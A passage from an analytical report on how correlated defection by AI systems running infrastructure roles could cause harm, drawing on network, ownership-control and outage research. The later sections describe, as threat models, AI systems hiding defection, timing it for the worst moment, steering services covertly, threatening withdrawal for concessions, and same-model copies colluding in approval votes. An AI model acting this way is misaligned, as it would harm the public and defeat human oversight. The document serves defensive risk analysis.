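The clearest positive result comes from Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*. They planted one false claim, an outdated notice about a change of data source, and counted how many agents came to rely on it. In five of the six software frameworks they tested, every agent did, even in some setups that included a reviewer. In two frameworks where workers report to a central supervisor, the claim's spread depended greatly on where it started. It reached every agent when planted with the supervisor, but only 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other when planted with a worker.

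Their explanation uses eigenvector centrality. Let β be the chance that an agent picks up a false claim from one neighbor in a round, and δ the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it. While few agents believe the claim, it spreads if:

βλ > δ

λ is the same eigenvalue as before. In the network of eight exchanges it is about 2.86. If AI agents occupied those points and dropped false claims half the time, an error would start to spread once each link passed it on more than 0.5/2.86, or about 17%, of the time. The most dangerous place for it to start would be the point with the highest eigenvector centrality, which is A.

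This result is encouraging for centrality, but a supervisor surrounded by workers is a very easy test because every measure would pick the supervisor. Xie and colleagues also tested a precaution, a filter that checks claims before passing them on. One of its settings reserves thorough checks for doubtful claims from influential agents, such as those that summarize or decide. Across its settings, the filter kept the false claim out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

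Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) studied much larger groups in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*. In each group, 10,000 simulated agents had settled on one of two words. The researchers replaced some agents with ones that always used the other word, and measured how many replacements it took to make the whole group switch. On their most uneven network, the median share needed was 3% if the replacements were at the hubs, 16% if they were placed at random, and 35% if they had the fewest links. The order was the same in every condition tested, but on a more even network the medians were closer together (6%, 13% and 15%).

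This setup resembles correlated defection more than a single planted error does, because many agents push in the same direction at once. It suggests that a fairly small number of defecting systems could shift a much larger group if they held the best-connected roles. However, the task was very simple. The agents chose between two words and remembered only five interactions, and their behavior came from older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. One of the four models also differed from the others on several results, including how the network's shape affected the share of stubborn agents needed when they were placed at random.

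*ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) reports a less favorable result. The study nudged one agent toward or away from a particular value, such as detachment from worldly concerns, and measured how far the group's final answers moved. Nudging a central agent generally had more effect, and an agent that received many other inputs was harder to move. The study then tested a simple formula based on those patterns. It multiplies an agent's general suggestibility by the share of final answers it can reach, then divides by one plus the number of inputs it receives.

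Over 144 combinations of value, network shape and position, the formula's correlation with the measured effect was 0.34, which accounts for only 12% of the variation. The correlation was highest when the agents formed a mesh (0.67), followed by a chain (0.52). In a star, with one agent at the center, it was −0.23, so the formula tended to rank the positions in slightly the wrong order. Xie and colleagues found the large effect of position in this same shape, so a plausible centrality measure can apparently fail in networks where position matters a lot. One likely reason for the failure is that the formula gives lower scores to agents with many inputs, and the center of a star has the most.

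Liu and colleagues also found, in a smaller set of 60 cases, that the worst-affected final answer typically moved 2.4 times as far as the average one. If that answer controls a treatment plant and the others are used in reports, ranking by the average would understate the harm.

The shape of a network may affect what kind of failure occurs as well as how large it is. In *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), pipelines of agents tended to lose information as it passed from one agent to the next. Where a central agent checked everyone's work, its standards gradually stopped matching what the workers were doing. An analyst testing a group of AI roles could use patterns like these to decide what to look for.

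Predictions improved when researchers measured how each agent handles errors instead of relying on its position. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) fed agents normal and faulty inputs and recorded how much each agent's output changed. They combined these responses along the links to predict the effect on the final answer. If W is the table of measured responses, the calculation sums I + W + W² + …, as the inoperability model does, but stops at the longest path through the workflow. Across three base models and six kinds of workflow, the average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression.

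The tasks were question answering, and the scores measure how much an answer changes rather than how often a task fails. But the method was also useful for repairs. Giving retrieved evidence to the agents it identified as weak raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points, while increasing the amount of text processed by 16%.

The same approach could work for AI roles if drills supply the measurements. Suppose one system in the invented country sends its output to four others, each of which lets through 5% of bad outputs, and another sends its output to only one, which lets through 80%. Ranking by degree would score the first system four times as high, but a bad output from it misleads an average of 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 systems, compared with 0.8 for the second. The measured figures may be too low for defection, because the faults in a drill are usually ordinary mistakes, and a defecting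 system would choose the faults most likely to get through.

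## Finding the combinations of roles that do most harm together

A ranking of single roles can mislead when several AI systems defect at once. Suppose a town's water passes through treatment and then pumping, and each stage can handle 10 units a day. AI systems run two treatment plants that handle 5 units each and three pumping stations that handle 6, 2 and 2. A system that defects shuts down its own plant or station, and the town then gets only as much water as the weaker stage can still handle.

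| Roles lost | Treatment left | Pumping left | Water delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small station | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| One treatment plant | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| The large station | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| The large station and one plant | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| The large station and a small one | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Both treatment plants | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The large pumping station is the worst single role to lose, but the worst pair to lose is the two treatment plants, so no single ranking of roles is right both when one system defects and when two do.

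The number of systems that might defect affects which role the town should protect. Suppose it can make only one role safe, perhaps by having people do the job. If at most one system will defect, the town should protect the large station, which raises the worst case from 4 units to 5. If two might defect, protecting the station does not improve the worst case, because the town could still lose both treatment plants. Protecting one of the plants would guarantee 2 units.

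Alderson, Brown and Carlyle (2015) argue in *Operational Models of Infrastructure Resilience* that ranking components by a single number is bound to mislead, because losing a component may be harmless on its own but disastrous if its backup fails too. They would prefer something like the *Shapley value*, which game theorists use to divide a group's joint result among its members. In the town, a role's Shapley value is the extra water lost when it fails, averaged over all the orders in which the five roles could fail one after another. The large station scores 3, each treatment plant 2.5 and each small station 1.

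These scores account for every combination, but they still produce a single list. The top two roles are the large station and one of the plants. Losing both leaves 4 units, which is no worse than losing the station alone.

### Searching for the worst set

An *attacker-defender model* looks directly for the *worst-case set*, the group of components of a given size whose joint loss does most damage. An imaginary attacker removes up to k components, and the operator then runs what remains as well as possible. If x is the set removed, y is the operator's plan and f(x, y) is the amount of service people get, the model solves:

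F(k) = min over x of [max over y of f(x, y)]

For any set of losses, the operator picks the plan that delivers the most service, so the attacker picks the set that leaves the operator's best plan delivering the least. Repeating the calculation for larger values of k shows how quickly service would decline. For the town, F is 10 with no losses, 4 with one and 0 with two.

Including the operator in the model helps avoid overestimating the harm from a failure. A pipeline that carries a lot of fuel may not matter much if the operator can send the fuel another way. Alderson and colleagues illustrate this with an invented fuel network of 16 locations, designed so that no single broken link cuts off any of them. But three of the locations have only two links each, and losing both would isolate that location.

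The attacker in this analysis can be imaginary. *Moving Away From Threat‐Based Analysis* (Alderson, Brown and Carlyle, 2014) recommends ignoring the cause of a disruption and asking only which losses would stop the system from working. An imaginary attacker is useful because analysts don't have to guess at scenarios or anyone's intentions.

However, the operator in the model always acts in people's interest. If an AI system decides how to reroute the water, it could defect along with the others and choose a bad plan, and F(k) would understate the harm. An analyst can allow for this by running the model again without rerouting.

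Trying every set soon becomes impractical, since 100 roles can form about 17 trillion sets of ten. The search is shorter for anything that flows through a network. A bottleneck is any group of links that every route has to cross, and the most a network can carry equals the capacity of its tightest bottleneck. The worst k losses are therefore the k largest links in some bottleneck, and the task is to find that bottleneck. In the town, the two stages are the bottlenecks. Pumping is more vulnerable to one loss because it contains the largest single role, and treatment is more vulnerable to two because it contains only two roles.

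### The Soviet railways in 1955

In 1955 two analysts at RAND, an American research organization, mapped how much military freight the Soviet rail network could carry toward Europe. Alderson, Brown and Carlyle returned to the map with a fourth colleague in 2013 and calculated the worst set of links to lose, for every number of losses up to seven:

| Links lost | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
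| Capacity left (thousand tons) | 163 | 127 | 97 | 73 | 49 | 32 | 15 | 0 |

For up to five losses, each worst set is the previous one plus one more link, so an ordered list would have worked. But the worst set of six shares only one link with the worst set of five, because a different bottleneck has become the most vulnerable. The worst set of seven again includes all five links from the worst set of five.

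The researchers also tested whether random sampling would find these sets, drawing 10,000 random combinations for each number of lost links. The random draws came close to the worst case when only a few links were lost, but fell far short of it when more were lost. Simulating random failures could therefore miss dangerous combinations of AI roles.

Common sense can't reliably identify even the single most vital link. The researchers built a network of nine links that can carry 20 units in all, and its most vital link is not the one with the greatest capacity, the one that carries the most traffic, or part of the tightest bottleneck. Losing that link cuts the network's capacity to 5 units, while losing any other leaves at least 10. The link with the greatest capacity can carry all 20 units, but the operator can also route them all around it. How vital a link is depends on how much it must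 carry even when the operator does everything possible to avoid using it.

They also showed how to build a network in which the worst sets of different sizes share no links, for any number of sizes. But a real network can come close to having a correct ordered list, as the rail network does, and the researchers accept that priority tiers can be a useful approximation when components don't interact much. Nobody can tell whether a list is a good approximation without working out some of the worst sets. The US government's list of critical assets assesses facilities one at a time, and the inoperability model adds up the effects of separate losses, so neither would reveal that a list is a poor approximation.

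### When a shared model decides what fails together

Defecting AI systems may not be able to choose any set of roles of a given size, as an attacker with a limited budget can. If training gives one model a dangerous goal, the systems most likely to defect together are those that run on that model, whatever their roles. Analysts can therefore find the sets that most need checking in the inventory's columns for underlying model and supplier. This also makes the search much easier, because if 100 roles run on six models, there are only 63 combinations of models to consider.

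Suppose the town uses two models and gives two roles to Model A and three to Model B. The tidy arrangement has Model A run both treatment plants and Model B run all three pumping stations, but then the town gets no water if either model defects. With the same number of roles each, Model A could instead run one treatment plant and the large pumping station, while Model B runs the other plant and the two small stations. The town would then still get 4 units of water if Model A defected and 5 if Model B did.

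A financial model gives some idea of how much a shared base model adds to the risk of AI agents failing together. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) estimates how much capital a firm would need to cover its AI agents' losses in all but the worst 1% of cases. A single agent requires $2,245. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, the figure falls to $153 each, because they rarely all have large losses at the same time. If all 256 share one base model, it is $782 each, about five times as much. The ratio depends on how strongly the paper assumes a shared base model ties the agents' failures together, and nobody knows how strong that tie is for defection.

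Worst-case sets are still worth calculating because they give an upper limit on the harm a given number of defections could do. Systems that can communicate might also coordinate across models, and if they did, the shared-model sets would be too small.

### How often different models fail together

Dividing roles among models helps only if the models don't fail together. Researchers have found a large overlap in the ordinary mistakes that models make.

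*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard to the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random guesses would have matched a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The second finding is more worrying because, if that pattern continues, buyers will have less variety to choose from as models improve.

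Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted this overlap into a number of independent opinions. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth about as much as n independent ones, where:

n = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

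The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

Correlations between pairs can also miss the case that matters most, in which every model fails. Suppose three systems each fail half the time, and any two of them fail together a quarter of the time, as independent systems would. All three might never fail together, or they might do so a quarter of the time, and the figures for pairs would be the same. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All of them failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, while the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.3%. That 5.2% is just 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

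One reason for the overlap is that models with different names may have much in common. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) points to overlapping training data, nearly identical designs and *distillation*, in which developers train one model to imitate another. A distilled model may inherit its teacher's exploitable defects. An inventory that records only each model's supplier would miss this, so it should also record which model, if any, the developer distilled each one from.

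### From shared errors to shared defection

None of these studies tested whether models would defect together, and their results are only weak evidence about it. A model that gets a mathematics problem wrong was presumably trying to get it right, whereas a defecting system does its job badly on purpose. Two models might misread the same sentence because they learned from the same websites, yet have different goals. Conversely, models whose mistakes never coincide might both conclude that a war or a blackout was a good time to defect.

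In the experiments, every model answers the same question, but deployed copies of one model have different instructions, information and opportunities, so some might defect while others keep working as usual. An event that all the copies could see would make their behavior more alike.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) distinguishes between models acting alike by default, because they are similar, and models adjusting their behavior to match each other. Studies of shared errors measure only the default similarity. Systems trying to defect together might do both, and the risk from deliberate matching could be high even between models with little in common.

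Shared training methods are a more direct reason to worry. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, considered seven methods for making AI systems behave as people intend and seven conditions under which those methods might fail. They start by noting that if ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, the same as with a single safeguard.

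They judged that three of the cheaper methods share nearly all their weaknesses. In the first, people rate a model's outputs and training rewards the outputs they prefer. In the second, an AI system does the rating, and in the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three might fail if a model learned early in training to fake good behavior. Six of the seven methods are also vulnerable if models behave well in training but generalize badly to new situations.

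If most developers rely on these methods, their models could go wrong for the same reason even if the companies share no code or data. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it is based on reasoning about each method, without measurements. But it covers the relevant kind of failure, which the larger experiments on shared errors do not.

Until someone measures correlated defection, an analyst could run the search under three assumptions about which roles would defect together: those using the same model, those using models from the same developer, or those using models trained by similar methods. Roles that appear in harmful sets under all three assumptions deserve attention first. Staged tests would provide better evidence. Researchers could give many models the same opportunity to misbehave and count how often they take it together, though a model that recognized the test might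 behave well only because it was being tested.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Windows, and many of them crashed. Its software had access to all these machines to protect them from attack. *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update* (Cho, Humphreys and colleagues, 2024) reports Microsoft's estimate that the update affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The outage still disrupted airlines, banks, retailers and emergency services around the world, because those machines ran important services. CrowdStrike's customers included 298 of the 500 largest American companies.

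This was a common-mode failure on a larger scale than Galaxy 4's. The insurer Parametrix estimated that it affected every airline among those 500 companies and roughly three-quarters of the top banks and health care organizations, 9to5Mac reported. The total cost to the 500 was about $5.4 billion. Healthcare Innovation reported estimated losses of $1.94 billion for health care, $1.15 billion for banking and $860 million for airlines.

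Tully, Rao and colleagues were already scanning hospitals' internet connections for ransomware attacks when the CrowdStrike outage began, so they had measurements from before, during and after it. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) reports that they detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, or 34%. Among the 553 whose outages showed up in scans of their internet addresses, 58% recovered within six hours, but 8% took more than two days. The affected services included fetal monitors, medical scans and staff access to patient records.

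Most airlines were back to normal after the weekend, but Delta canceled at least 700 more flights on Monday, July 22, about two-thirds of all cancellations worldwide that day. Banks had temporary trouble with transactions, account access and staff logins. Dark Reading reported that CrowdStrike estimated 97% of the affected computers were working again by July 25. Four days later, CrowdStrike's chief executive put the figure at about 99%. Many repairs were slow because somebody had to go to each machine.

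Tully and colleagues measured the hospitals' connections from outside, so they couldn't see whether staff had found a way around the problem, and more than half of the 1,098 affected services were either irrelevant to patients or impossible to identify. They also studied only organizations that used one brand of patient-record software. Still, few other common-mode failures have such detailed measurements of recovery. Analysts would have learned much less from total internet traffic, which gave limited information about the outage, according to researchers writing for the Internet Society.

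The most useful finding for AI roles is that airlines hit by the same fault at the same time took very different lengths of time to recover. Fallback time therefore needs a separate estimate for each organization, because a sector average would hide any that would recover as slowly as Delta did.

Defection could be harder to recover from than the CrowdStrike outage. A crashed computer is obvious, and CrowdStrike and Microsoft both released tools to repair the damage. A defecting AI system might keep working and give false reports, and the supplier's own systems might run on the same model. Recovery could be easier in one respect, because a supplier that hosts a model centrally could disconnect it from all its customers within minutes. But the customers would all lose it at the same time, and some might not be able to manage without it.

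### What a second supplier is worth

The obvious remedy is to buy AI systems from several suppliers. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) recommends this to governments for critical systems, especially military ones. It mainly addresses the risk that a small group could use AI to seize power, perhaps with systems that are secretly loyal to them. But the argument also applies to AI systems that act for themselves, since an entire AI workforce could come from a few compromised systems.

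How much a second supplier helps depends on where it goes. Suppose each model has a 1% chance of defecting during some period, and that all its copies defect together. If two models have chances p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their failures is ρ, then the chance that both defect is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The town's chance of losing all its water is then:

| Arrangement | If the models are independent | If the correlation is 0.3 |
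|---|---|---|
| One model for everything | 1% | 1% |
| One model for each stage | 1.99% | 1.69% |
| Both models in each stage | 0.01% | 0.31% |

Giving each stage its own model is worse than using a single model throughout, because the town is now at risk if either model defects. Mixing the models within each stage is much better. A correlation of 0.3 between the two models' defections makes a complete failure about 30 times as likely as it would be if they were independent, but the risk is still less than a third of what it is with a single model. A partial failure becomes more likely, since either model might defect. Mixing is therefore worthwhile for a service that can run at half capacity, but not for one where losing half would be as bad as losing everything.

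Experiments with AI-written software suggest that writing several versions of a program separately helps much less than it would if the versions failed independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defense program and often made the same mistakes. AI agents wrote the new versions, and 48 passed the initial checks. In a million tests, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

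Having three versions vote on each answer still helped, cutting average failures per million tests from 387 to 131. About two-thirds of the possible trios never failed, so the other third averaged roughly 416 failures, slightly more than the average single version. Choosing the right trio therefore mattered more than having three versions.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems. Having five programs vote raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the improvement independent programs would have given. When one model had written all the programs, the gain was less than 30% of what independent programs would have given. Their standard was stricter in one way, because a group counted as correct only if it passed every test for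 a problem.

Choosing a model from a different supplier may help less than either result suggests. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used models' internal activity to estimate how often pairs of models both represent the same false claim as true. Choosing the two models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the internal activity, the rate rose slightly. The formula above helps explain these results. If two models are each wrong 20% of the time, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.2%, and a slightly less accurate second model would cancel the gain.

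Using a variety of systems can reduce accuracy. In Kohli's experiments, the best single judge did about as well as the panel of nine or better, so a buyer who insists on variety may have to accept some weaker systems. Each additional supplier also means another contract, another round of testing and another set of staff to train. For roles with little leverage, a single good model will often be the better choice. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), which is about decisions such as hiring and lending, also warns against condemning the use of one algorithm by quickly comparing it to planting a single crop.

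The strongest evidence in the CrowdStrike case that diversity helps comes from companies that ran a different operating system. The technology sector suffered least, according to 9to5Mac, because most developers run their systems on Linux, which the faulty update did not affect. For AI roles, the equivalent would be a backup that isn't a language model, such as a simple automatic controller or trained staff. These are slower and less capable than a second AI system, but they share no training data or alignment methods with the first.

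Customers may not buy protection against a supplier's failure unless somebody requires it. In 2016 an attack disabled Dyn, a company that many websites relied on to direct visitors to the right address. *No Time for Downtime* (2022) tracked about 168,000 of Dyn's customers and found that 40% of those among the 100 most popular sites responded by switching to another supplier or adding a second one, but only 15% of those in the top 500,000 did.

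## When the danger is control and not an outage

The models described so far treat a component as working, lost, or running at reduced capacity. The main objection to ranking roles with these methods is that those states suit a crashed computer or a flooded substation but cover only part of what a defecting AI system could do. It could keep a service running while steering it, wait for the worst moment, hide what it was doing, or threaten to stop working.

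### What an outage model misses

No measure based on lost output can detect steering. Suppose the AI system that runs the town's large pumping station keeps pumping but sends one district's share of the water to another. The town still receives 10 units a day, so its inoperability is zero, and a search for worst-case sets would find no harm. The first district has lost its water, but none of these models tracks who receives it.

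Average harm understates the harm an AI system could do by choosing when to defect. Suppose losing a role would do 1 unit of harm in an ordinary week and 20 in the one week of the year when reserves are lowest. An accident at a random time would do (51 × 1 + 20)/52, or about 1.4 units, on average. A system that waited for the worst week would do 20 units, about 15 times as much.

Fallback time and recovery rates don't limit the harm from defection while it stays hidden, because people don't start taking over until they know something is wrong. A system that wastes 2% of a service's output for 200 days before anyone notices loses four days of output, more than a complete three-day outage would, and the loss might never appear in a record of past incidents. *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023) gives a reason to expect some defection to be hidden. If people penalize the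 misbehavior they catch, training could produce a system that doesn't misbehave, or one that misbehaves only when people are unlikely to find out. Christiano thought it unclear which was more likely.

A threat to withdraw may cause no loss if people give in to it. *The power of corporate control in the global ownership network* (Mizuno, Doi and Kurizaki, 2020) reports that the state-owned State Grid Corporation of China owns 40% of the National Grid Corporation of the Philippines, and that Philippine senators have worried that China could shut off the power in a conflict. This worry affects Philippine politics even though the power is still on.

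Outage models work better for threats than for the other three, because the loss they calculate is also the size of the threat. They don't show what a system could gain by making it. If officials see a 20% chance that a system would carry out a threat to cause $10 billion in damage, they would be better off on average conceding anything worth less than $2 billion. The system could then make the same threat again, and after a few rounds the concessions might cost more than the outage would have. But people learn from an open threat which system to replace, so the threat should lose most of its force once they can manage without that system. Fallback time therefore helps to show how long a threat would last.

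### Would an AI system break what it needs?

AI systems depend on the infrastructure they help to run, and for now they also need people to repair it. A system that wanted to keep operating would therefore have good reason to keep the grid on. An outage ranking may give its highest scores to the disasters that such a system would have the most reason to avoid, even if it defected.

This argument is about how likely a system is to cause an outage, which leverage doesn't measure, but it is more useful for predicting what form defection would take. It is a reason to think a long, general blackout is less likely and quiet control of the grid is more likely by comparison.

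A system's own dependence on infrastructure is also a weaker deterrent against some outages than others. Hospitals and card payments could stop for weeks without much effect on a data center. Like the grid adviser, a system might have copies elsewhere, and backup generators could cover a short blackout. A short outage might be enough, because a system doesn't always have to stay in operation to do serious harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a brief action can have lasting consequences. Not every defecting system would care about its own future either, and one that expected its developer to replace it next month might have little to lose.

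An AI system that threatened an outage would not need to cause one if people gave in, although they would have less reason to believe the threat if the system depended on the same grid. The argument that an AI has an incentive to keep its own infrastructure running therefore seems strongest for long outages of electricity and communications. It is a poor reason to leave AI roles in those sectors unprotected, because an AI with authority over a grid could use it to exert control as well as to shut off power.

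### How many points does it take to steer a network?

Control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and thermostats, has a precise definition of control. A system is *controllable* if, by choosing the right inputs, someone could move it from any state to any other in a finite time. In 2011 Liu, Slotine and Barabási, in *Controllability of complex networks*, applied this definition to large networks. They described a network by the equation:

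dx/dt = Ax + Bu

Here x lists the state of every point, such as the amount of traffic passing through it. A gives how strongly the points influence each other, u lists the outside inputs, and B shows which points receive them. Points that need separate inputs are *driver nodes*, and the aim is to find the smallest set that gives control of the whole network.

Testing every possible set of driver nodes, the points that need their own input, would take far too long, and the strength of each link is usually unknown. Liu and colleagues proved that a map of the links is enough to find the smallest set in almost all cases. The method is to pick as many links as possible, with no two starting at the same point and no two ending at the same point. Any point without a picked link leading to it is a driver node. With N points and M picked links, there are N − M driver nodes, or 1 if N − M is zero.

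In a chain, where each point leads to the next, every link can be picked and only the first point needs an input. A hub needs many more inputs. In the invented country, one AI system writes updates for 30 pump agents. All 30 links start at that system, so only one can be picked. No picked link leads to the update writer or to the other 29 pump agents, so each of them needs its own input, which makes 30 driver nodes in a network of 31 points.

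Driver nodes tend not to be hubs, because a hub can steer only one of its neighbors independently and the others need inputs of their own. When Liu and colleagues divided the nodes of two standard model networks into three equal groups by number of links, driver nodes were considerably more common in the group with the fewest links. Across the real networks they studied, driver nodes had fewer links than average or about the same number. The share of nodes that had to be driven was 32.5% in the Texas power grid and 82% in a network of American corporate ownership, while a network of 77 people in a manufacturing company needed only one driver node.

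A pump agent is a driver node because nothing else in the network can steer it independently. That doesn't mean it can steer anything else, so its status as a driver node doesn't show that the AI systems to worry about are in obscure positions. A defecting system would also need far less than full control. In this model, the update writer can't put the 30 pumps into every possible combination of settings, but one harmful combination might be enough.

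Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011), in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, raised a more basic objection. The 2011 model assumes that a point never changes unless another point or an outside input acts on it. Most real components do change by themselves. A nerve cell returns to its resting level, and a population of animals rises or falls with births and deaths. Cowan and colleagues added this behavior to the equation for each point:

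dxᵢ/dt = −pᵢxᵢ + Σₖ aᵢₖxₖ + Σⱼ bᵢⱼuⱼ

The new term, −pᵢxᵢ, pulls point i back toward its normal state at a rate pᵢ. Mathematically, it acts as a link from the point to itself. Picking all of these self-links leaves no point left over, so a single input can control the whole network, provided it connects to enough points that all the others lie downstream of them.

For the pumps, the number of inputs falls from 30 to one. If each pump drifts back to its normal setting at a slightly different rate, a carefully timed sequence of signals from the update writer could, in theory, put all 30 into any combination of settings. Cowan and colleagues took this as a sign that the approach depends too much on a modeling choice, not as a practical conclusion about real networks. They thought it more important to ask whether a system is almost uncontrollable. They conceded that the original assumption may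 be reasonable when someone wants to steer a network faster than its points change by themselves.

Two related measures come closer to what a ranking needs. *Control centrality and hierarchical structure in complex networks* (Liu, Slotine and Barabási, 2012) scores each point by how much of the network it could control alone, because a network usually has many different smallest sets of driver nodes. The update writer would score 2 out of 31 under the original assumption and 31 out of 31 under Cowan's. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) puts the changing quantities on the links instead of the points, and each point separately sets what it sends along each of its outgoing links. In a study of 38 real networks, driver nodes in this version tended to be points with many outgoing links. The update writer would be the only driver node, which is sensible because it can send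 a different update to each pump agent.

These scores all come from the same map of 31 points, but the update writer looks important on some and not on others. An analyst would do better to follow the settings links outward from each role and add up the people served by everything downstream. If each of the 30 pump agents serves 300,000 people, the update writer could affect 9 million of the country's 10 million people. That sum measures how many people would depend on the update writer's good behavior, though not whether it could control the pumps precisely.

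### Control through ownership

A holding company's head office could close for a week without affecting the factories the company owns. A ranking based on outages would give the office almost no weight, even though the company's directors decide what the factories do. Economists have tried for decades to measure this kind of control, and AI roles that involve making decisions for others raise similar problems.

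The best-known study is by Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011), in *The network of global corporate control*. They started with 43,060 transnational corporations in a 2007 database and traced their owners and subsidiaries, which produced a network of 600,508 companies and shareholders joined by about a million ownership links. In their simplest model, a shareholder with more than half of a company controls it completely and the other shareholders don't control it at all. A shareholder's total control is then:

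cᵢ = Σⱼ Cᵢⱼvⱼ + Σⱼ Cᵢⱼcⱼ

Cᵢⱼ is i's control over company j, and vⱼ is the company's value, measured by its revenue. The first sum covers companies that i controls directly, and the second covers whatever those companies control in turn. If one firm owns 60% of a second, which owns 60% of a third, the first firm has a claim on only 36% of the third one's profits but controls it fully. The researchers also corrected for companies that own shares in each other, since the formula would otherwise count the same control several times.

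"The Network of Global Corporate Control" reports that 737 shareholders held 80% of the control over the value of all the corporations studied. Those shareholders made up 0.61% of the companies and shareholders in the ranking, while 80% of the revenue was spread across 4.35%. A core of 147 corporations, closely tied by ownership, held nearly 40% of the control and had almost full control over itself. Three-quarters of them were financial firms. The concentration was similar under three ways of inferring control from ownership.

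Shareholders who have control don't necessarily use it. Vitali and colleagues acknowledged that no study had shown whether the core had ever acted as a bloc. They also noted that, in theory, financial institutions generally don't buy shares to run companies, although there is evidence that some do. Faust (2014), in *Global Corporate Control*, objected to popular claims that 147 financial groups govern the world, because institutional investors don't always want the same things or try to influence managers.

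Mizuno and colleagues criticized the measure itself, because a 50% threshold misses shareholders who could reach a majority by combining direct and indirect holdings. In their example, B owns 40% of company A, and C and D own 30% each. D is a company owned equally by C and another investor, E. No shareholder has a majority in either company, so under the threshold rule nobody has control.

Their alternative builds on the Shapley–Shubik index, which scores a voter by how often its vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one. C and E each have an even chance of controlling D. If C controls D, it commands 60% of A and so controls A outright. If E controls D, then B, C and E each have a one-in-three chance of controlling A. C's overall chance of controlling A is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓ = ⅔. B and E each have a ⅙ chance, even though B owns the largest direct stake in A.

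Mizuno and colleagues applied this method to 49 million companies and 69 million shareholders as of 2016, and found that governments held more control than earlier work had recognized and financial institutions held less. The index measures only the potential for control. *The flow of corporate control in the global ownership network* (Mizuno, Doi and Kurizaki, 2023) later extended the index to companies in the middle of an ownership chain, whose influence earlier models had measured poorly. *Financial Intermediaries and Capital Centralization in Global FDI* (2026) uses both measures. AI systems will often be in a similar middle position, passing on decisions that formally belong to someone else.

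The same arithmetic applies to approvals. Suppose a grid company needs approval from two of three parties (a human operator, an AI adviser and an AI safety checker) before it switches a major line. Each approver appears to have a third of the power. If both AI systems run on Model A and would defect together, Model A has all the power. It could approve a switch that the operator opposed and block one that the operator wanted. An inventory that looked at each role separately would miss this, because it would record each AI system as subject to approval by others. Faust's objection that copies of a model may not act as a bloc applies here too, but a safety check should not depend on the copies disagreeing.

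### Using a central position to watch or exclude

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described another kind of control in their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*. Global networks for finance and communications tend to concentrate on a few hubs, usually because that is efficient. A state with legal or physical authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the *panopticon effect*, or cut others off from it, which they call the *chokepoint effect*. To do either, the state also needs laws and agencies that can make use of its authority.

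One of their main examples is SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium that carries payment messages between the world's banks. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT records to trace terrorist financing. In 2012 the European Union required SWIFT to disconnect the Iranian banks it had sanctioned, which made it much harder for Iran to receive payments for its exports.

An outage analysis would have shown very little loss in either case. SWIFT worked normally while the Treasury studied its records, and when SWIFT disconnected the Iranian banks, nearly all its other customers could still send messages. In the inoperability model, removing a small share of payment traffic counts as a small loss. For the excluded banks, the loss was close to total, and the purpose of excluding them was to change their government's behavior.

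Centrality measures do somewhat better here than they did at predicting blackouts. Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues (2026), in *Power and Control in Complex Networks*, review ways of measuring power from a position in a network. They recommend *flow betweenness* for studying coercion between states:

Cᵢ = Σ mⱼₖ(i)

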